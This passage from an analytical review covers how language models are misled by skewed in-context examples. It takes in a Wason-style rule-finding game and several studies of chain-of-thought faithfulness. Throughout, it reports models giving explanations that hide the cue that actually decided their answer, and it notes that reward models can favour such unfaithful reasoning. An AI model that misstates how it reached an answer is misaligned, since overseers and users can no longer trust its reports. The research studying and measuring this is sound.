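Five of the six models followed the false theory more often than the facts. The Reality Rate leaves out answers that match neither the theory nor the facts, so readers need the other columns to interpret it. A model that matched the facts on 6 percent of questions, the theory on 4 percent and neither on the rest would have a Reality Rate of 60 percent, higher than that of any model in the table.

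The demonstrations caused most of the drop in the Reality Rate. In tests on Qwen3 models, removing only the demonstrations raised the rate by an average of 29.8 percentage points, while removing only the accompanying statement raised it by 7.5. Removing both raised it by 43.8.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are worse at resisting false rules, because the Reality Rate fell from 27.6 percent in the smallest Qwen3 model to 24.1 percent in the one with 14 billion weights. But the models with 4 and 8 billion weights scored 27.7 and 27.5 percent, so the fall comes entirely from the largest model, and the figures support only the weaker claim that size didn't help. The larger models did get better at using examples, though not at judging when to use them. Over the same range of sizes, scores on ICLEval rose from 44.9 to 72.3 percent. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) describe ICLEval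 in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* as a test of exact copying and rule learning that uses meaningless strings, so factual knowledge doesn't help.

Training can make this worse or better. *Symbol tuning* trains models on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols, so that they must rely on the demonstrations. It cut the 14-billion-weight model's Reality Rate from 24.1 to 8.3 percent. Li and colleagues instead trained on a mix of examples whose rule applies to the query and examples whose rule does not. This raised the rate to 36.9 percent and improved the ICLEval score, though the 4-billion-weight model's Reality Rate barely changed.

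Whether 24 newtons is a mistake depends on how one reads the prompt. The word "actual" suggests real physics, but the user has also defined the theory's force as the object's actual net force, and every worked example uses the theory. Someone who took the task to be "continue in the same way" would answer 24 even if they knew the theory was false. The researchers used people only to check the scoring, so we don't know how often a person would answer 8. Asking each model afterwards whether the theory is true would help separate a wrong belief from a different reading of the task.

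### Choosing the next example

In all these tests, the experimenter picks the examples. If the model could select additional ones, it could resolve an ambiguity itself by picking a case where the possible rules give different answers.

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied how people infer a rule from examples. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. They proposed other triples, heard whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they felt ready. Only six were right the first time, though 21 eventually found the rule. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" and tries 10, 12, 14 will hear yes, but that triple fits both rules, so they still won't know whether their guess is right.

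*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapts the game for language models. Each starting triple fits four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The model has up to 45 turns. In each turn, it guesses the rule, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits.

Suppose the hidden rule is "the middle number is the largest" and the model guesses "all odd". If it tests 5, 21, 7, which fits its guess, the answer is yes and the guess could still be right. If it tests 4, 20, 6, which breaks its guess, the answer is also yes, which shows that the guess is wrong. The researchers call the first kind of test compatible and the second incompatible. They measure *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, by the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests.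 A lower ratio means more bias.

They also tried a prompt that told the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose one with the opposite property.

| Model | Success | Ratio | Success with "opposites" prompt | Ratio with "opposites" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
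| Qwen3-14B, without | 23% | 0.72 | 29% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, without | 6% | 0.35 | 6% | 0.30 |

In Wason's study, the participants who were right the first time had an average ratio of 1.79, and the others 0.24. Every model in the table had a ratio below 1. Across models and prompts, higher ratios were loosely associated with more success. Qwen3-14B without written reasoning had the highest ratio and still failed more than three-quarters of the time. Proposing a triple that doesn't fit its guessed rule only helps a model if it then draws the right conclusion from the reply.

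The jump in Qwen3-32B's success suggests that its choice of tests had limited it. A second prompt, which asked for both the rule and its opposite, helped all six models that reasoned before answering but did not generally help the others. The success rate of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 33 to 10 percent. The success measure is somewhat lenient, because a game counts as a success if any guess in 45 turns is right, so a model could succeed partly by working through a list of likely rules.

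Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge an objection to the measure. A test that fits the current guess can still disprove it if the hidden rule is narrower. Suppose the possible rules are "multiple of 3" and "multiple of 6", and the next test is 15. This test is incompatible with a guess of "multiple of 6", which a yes would disprove, and compatible with a guess of "multiple of 3", which a no would disprove. In both cases 15 is the best kind of number to try, because it fits only one of the two rules. Yet the ratio would count it as a sign of open-mindedness in a model that guesses "multiple of 6" and of bias in one that guesses "multiple of 3". The ratio is a reasonable guide in the game, where the hidden rules are mostly broad, but a fairer measure would count how often a model picks a case that fits some of the remaining possible rules and not others.

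## What written reasoning changes and what it leaves out

Some models in these rule-finding tests wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Doing so could keep biased examples from misleading a model, because the model can check a pattern against the question before answering. Readers can also inspect the stated reasoning. But a model can answer correctly and still give a false account of how it reached the answer, so the answer and the reasoning need separate tests.

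### A right answer and a real reason

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that reasoning can be correct yet unfaithful, or faithful yet incorrect. Suppose a prompt states that yes means "multiple of 3", labels 12, 18, 30 and 42 as yes and 10 and 25 as no, and asks about 15.

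| What the model writes | What produced the answer | Answer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 is 3 × 5, so yes | dividing by 3 | right | real |
| 15 is 3 × 5, so yes | yes was the most common answer | right | not real |
| All the yes examples are multiples of 6, so no | the multiple-of-6 pattern | wrong | real |
| 15 is not a multiple of 3, so no | the multiple-of-6 pattern | wrong | not real |

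The text is identical in the first two rows, so nobody could tell them apart by reading it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model's internal computation resembled looking up the sum of "something near 36" and "something near 60", but when asked for its method, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

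Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The soundness condition is doubtful, because an accurate record of bad reasoning would fail it, and Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't strictly necessary. The third condition matters most for skewed examples, since it requires the text to mention any pattern in the examples that changed the answer.

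### When every right answer is A

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). They then asked new questions whose correct answer was not (A) and let the models reason before answering.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in the favoured position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer. The largest fall in accuracy across all the biases Turpin and colleagues tested was 36 percent. Those biases included a user suggesting an answer, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of reordering alone.

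Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried the same prompt on a later version of GPT-3.5 and found too little bias to study.

*BeHonest* turned the test into a benchmark score, which it calls the inconsistency rate:

inconsistency rate = (accuracy after ordinary examples − accuracy after biased examples) / accuracy after ordinary examples.

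A model whose accuracy falls from 60 to 45 percent has a rate of 25 percent, because it has lost a quarter of its original accuracy. The benchmark leaves out questions whose answer is A, so a model that always answered A after the biased examples would get every question wrong and have a rate of 100 percent.

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 17.8% | 2.5% |
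| Llama-3-70B | 31.0% | 1.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 27.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 50.5% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.1% | 49.6% |

Reasoning reduced the rate in all nine models. It almost eliminated the effect in Llama-3-70B but barely helped Mistral-7B. Part of the improvement could come from the formula, which divides the loss in accuracy by the accuracy after ordinary examples. If reasoning raises that accuracy from 40 to 80 percent, a 10-point loss counts as 12.5 percent instead of 25. But that can't explain a fall from 31 to 1 percent.

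These figures are good evidence that reasoning helps a model resist a skewed sample. They don't measure whether its stated reasons are true, because the score uses only accuracy. A model with a rate of 3 percent could still give a false reason every time the pattern misled it. *BeHonest* classifies the test as one of honesty, but it acknowledges that inconsistent answers may come from the way models generate text and doesn't try to separate that from dishonesty.

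### The old tests and newer models

Chua and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason before answering the Hindsight Neglect prompts, in which the result of every example bet matches the correct verdict. They also ran a control missing from the original contest, using examples in which the result matched the verdict only half the time. The model gave the wrong verdict on 13.2 percent of the queries after the mixed examples and 47.6 percent after the misleading ones. The misleading examples therefore accounted for about 34 percentage points of the error, even though the model could work out the expected value before answering. Repetitive Algebra, where most examples share a solution, did not affect the same model when it reasoned.

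By 2025, both tasks were easy for models trained to reason at length. Gema and colleagues tested three: Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. They varied how much reasoning they asked for, and could switch it off completely for Claude. Most of the models were near-perfect, and accuracy hardly changed with the length of the reasoning.

Written reasoning was thus not enough for GPT-3.5, and more of it made little difference to the newer models. The improvement more likely came from better training than from longer reasoning. The tasks had also been public for about two years, so the newer models may have seen them or similar ones in training.

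### Predicting grades

Gema and colleagues found a different pattern on a task of their own. They gave each model facts about a student, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress, and asked it to predict the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. The 500 students came from a public dataset. Study hours had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73, while several other features had little or no connection with them.

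Without examples, Claude Opus 4 at first based its predictions on reasonable factors. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with longer reasoning, as did DeepSeek-R1 to some extent. Qwen3-32B improved, and the other four models showed no clear trend.

The instructions told the models, in capital letters, to use their whole budget for reasoning, which probably exaggerated the effect. When the models chose the length themselves, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse on longer answers.

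Examples largely solved the problem. When Gema and colleagues added 8 or 16 randomly chosen students with their real grades, every model's predictions improved. Longer reasoning no longer made them worse, except in o3-mini. In this task, the shortcut came from the models' assumptions about students, and a representative sample corrected it.

That doesn't mean the models had inferred a rule about grades. Their written reasoning showed them looking for the students in the prompt who most resembled the new one, and the improvement came from these comparisons. Such a method depends heavily on which students happen to be in the prompt. In a random sample of n students, the correlation between grades and an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of

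1/√(n − 1),

which is 0.38 for 8 students and 0.26 for 16. Sleep could easily look important by chance. Gema and colleagues did not test samples chosen to mislead. Eight students whose grades rose with their hours of sleep would show whether longer reasoning corrects a skewed sample or leads the model to rely on it more.

### When reasoning makes a rule harder to find

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether models could work out a game's rules from a short transcript of legal play. The games were altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em, blackjack and a dice game, each combining normal rules with special ones the researchers had invented. The model had to state the rules, and GPT-4o judged whether each statement matched the real rule.

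The chess version had eight types of piece, four with normal rules and four with special ones. One special piece moved any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Each set of four rules was drawn from six, so there were 15 possible sets of each kind and 225 transcripts, one for each combination.

Most models stated the normal rules correctly more than 90 percent of the time. On one special chess rule, models that did not reason at length, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55 to 65 percent, while the reasoning models scored below 25 percent. The reasoning models also scored lower on the special rules in the other games.

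To find out why, the researchers read the reasoning behind the failures of three models. For DeepSeek-R1 in chess, they sorted 1,109 errors as follows.

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Using arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating pieces as numbers | 47.4% |
| Generalising from too few examples | 22.3% |
| Inventing a rule that nothing in the transcript supported | 17.2% |
| Stopping too early or too late | 7.3% |
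| Breaking the problem into the wrong parts | 5.8% |

Generalising from too few examples is the error closest to adopting a shortcut, because the model settles on a pattern that fits the examples it has seen and doesn't check it further. Misplaced arithmetic was the most common type of error for all three models in every game.

Jin and colleagues explain the harm with a formula for how an error changes from one step of reasoning to the next:

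new error = (1 − γα) × old error + γ × noise.

Here γ is how far the model moves its belief at that step, and α is how well the step addresses the real problem. If γ is 0.5 and α is 1, the step halves the error. If the model is pursuing something misleading and α is −0.5, the step multiplies the error by 1.25. A few misdirected steps can leave the model further from the rule than when it started.

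They use this to derive a best length of reasoning, with errors falling before it and rising after it. However, if γ, α and the amount of noise stay the same throughout, the expected squared error can fall towards a limit or keep growing, but it can't fall and then rise. The best length exists only if later steps are worse than earlier ones in some way. The formula helps in thinking about the errors, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning must go wrong.

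A more serious weakness of the comparison between models is that they differ in size. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested and QwQ each have 32 billion weights, and Grok-3-Mini is the small model in its family. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are much larger. Size could account for part of the gap, although the reasoning models also included OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o was also both one of the models tested and the judge.

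A fairer comparison would run the same model with and without written reasoning. Jhaveri and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B in their number game, and the model succeeded more often with it. But in that game the model could test its guesses, whereas a model given a transcript has no way to find out that an early guess was wrong.

Jin and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning. They gave the models a template with separate steps for listing the pieces, proposing rules and checking them, added worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and limited the reasoning to 1,000 tokens. With all three changes, the reasoning models did better than the non-reasoning models in most games. Accuracy on three of the special rules in chess and dice rose by 20 to 40 percent. The worked examples may have helped by showing what sort of rule to look for, so the gains may not all come from better-organised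 reasoning. Still, the results suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than whether a model reasons at all.

### Do reasoning models mention the pattern?

Chua and colleagues read 116 explanations that GPT-3.5 gave after a bias in the examples had led it to a wrong answer. The biases were an example with a wrong label, a black square next to each correct option, and Hindsight Neglect. None of the explanations mentioned the bias's influence. Only 15 came from Hindsight Neglect, too few to rule out occasional disclosure. A model that disclosed the pattern 18 percent of the time would still leave it out of all 15 explanations about one time in twenty.

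Models trained to reason acknowledge the influence of misleading cues more often than ordinary models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared the two kinds of model on several such cues. They posed each question with and without the cue and kept the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue favoured. A second language model then judged whether the reasoning described the cue's effect, and merely repeating the cue did not count.

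One cue was a pattern in the demonstrations, which were easy questions with a black square beside the correct option. The query then had a square beside an option that could be wrong.

| Model | Switched answers that disclosed the square |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary models | 3% |

With a wrongly labelled example, Gemini mentioned the influence 49 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the best ordinary model. The reasoning models mentioned the influence of their examples much more often than ordinary models did, but with the square they still left it out in most cases.

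The real disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. Models changed their answers 1 to 5 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, such as small changes in wording, while the cues usually changed 10 to 30 percent of answers. In the worst case, up to half of the switches had nothing to do with the cue, so a faithful explanation would not have mentioned it. This can't explain the difference between the two types of model unless ordinary models switch by chance far more often.

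When Gemini did disclose the square, it wrote that its own calculation favoured (A) but that it needed to choose the marked option. This explanation is faithful, and the answer may be reasonable, because the square had marked the correct option in every example and a reader could take it for an answer key. Whether following the square is a mistake depends on what the user wanted, but an explanation that leaves it out is misleading either way.

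Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. Developers trained DeepSeek-R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, whereas they often train ordinary models with a *reward model*, which scores the whole reply, including the reasoning. A reward model may score a confident argument higher than an admission that a hint changed the answer. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a reward model, it gave higher scores to the unfaithful replies. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the developers' reward models.

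### Newer models and hints in the question

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, but put the hints in the query instead of the examples. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint from 39.7 percent of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted this rate poorly.

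One of the six hints resembles the "always A" test. Young reordered the options in the query to put a chosen wrong answer in position (A), but included no examples with the answer A, so the model had no pattern to follow. It changed only 186 of 5,976 answers to the chosen option, or 3 percent, which is within the range Chua and Evans attribute to chance. Young left this hint out of the main comparison of disclosure rates.

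The rates also depend on the method used to classify the reasoning. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found acknowledgements in 69.7 percent of the affected answers. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, found them in 82.6 percent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 percent, respectively. A phrase search can count a passing mention of a hint as an admission that it mattered, so the lower figures probably better reflect how often the reasoning admits the hint's influence.

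In a simple keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5 percent of the affected cases, but in their final reply in only 28.6 percent. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final replies are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the reply will miss most of the disclosures.

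A hint that leads to the right answer may be especially hard to detect. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If patterns in demonstrations work the same way, a shortcut that usually succeeds would cause few errors, and the model would rarely mention it in its explanation.

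### Training away the influence

Chua and colleagues tried to make models less sensitive to misleading features with a method called *bias-augmented consistency training*. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question with written reasoning, from a prompt without any misleading feature.
2. The researchers add a feature that favours a randomly chosen answer.
3. They train the model to produce its original reasoning in response to the altered prompt.

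The method doesn't require correct answers, because the goal is for the model to reason the same way with and without the added feature. The feature favours a randomly chosen answer, because if it always favoured a wrong one, the model could learn to avoid the answer it favoured.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 with only one bias, a user suggesting an answer, and tested it on nine biases. They measured how often the model chose the wrong answer that a biasing feature favoured, then subtracted how often it chose that answer without the feature. They also further trained a control model on its own replies to ordinary prompts. The table gives the results in percentage points.

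| Bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| An example has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares mark the answers | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect carried over to all three biases in the examples, although the model had not trained on misleading demonstrations. Chua and colleagues report an average reduction of 37 percent for the eight untrained biases, or about 29 percent compared with the control, which also improved from the extra training. For the black squares, the control accounts for 18 of the 31 points.

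The training also reduced errors that are hard to spot. In one case, a wrong label in the examples led GPT-3.5 to argue that a falling stock of capital goods promotes growth, because businesses might be replacing old equipment with better technology. The argument is consistent and supports the answer, but the answer is wrong. Such cases made up 27.2 percent of the GPT-3.5 replies that the researchers reviewed on MMLU questions before consistency training, and 15.1 percent after it.

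The trained model's explanations were more faithful only in the sense that its examples had less hidden influence on its answers. The model did not become more likely to mention that influence when it occurred. None of the 75 affected explanations that the researchers read for the three example biases mentioned the cause.

Consistency training also requires someone to decide which features a model should ignore. This is easy with a black square, but a pattern in the demonstrations may be the rule the user wants the model to learn. A model trained to ignore every unexplained regularity could not infer "multiple of 3" from examples. The results showed no sign of such a loss. On TruthfulQA, the one test set where ordinary examples helped GPT-3.5, accuracy with examples was 74 percent before training and 71 percent after, and the control also scored 71 percent.

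### Training the admission

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) let models follow a hint but trained them to state its influence in their reasoning. A second model used the reasoning to predict how the first would have answered without the hint, and the training rewarded reasoning that made this prediction accurate. When the reasoning left out the hint's influence, the model rewrote it to include that influence and trained on the new version.

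A model could game such a reward by always claiming that a hint had influenced it. The score for detecting influence guards against this:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared).

A model that always confessed would get 100 percent on the first share and zero on the second, so its score would be zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points in experiments with large open models. The score did not improve for hints that steered a model away from an answer.

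The same idea could apply to demonstrations. Suppose a model sees 12, 18 and 30 labeled yes and 10, 14 and 25 labeled no, and answers no for 15. The second model would read this reasoning and predict what the first model would answer if 27 replaced 30. If the first model had written only about 15, the second would have no reason to expect a change. If it had written that every yes example was a multiple of 6, the second could predict that the answer would switch to yes.
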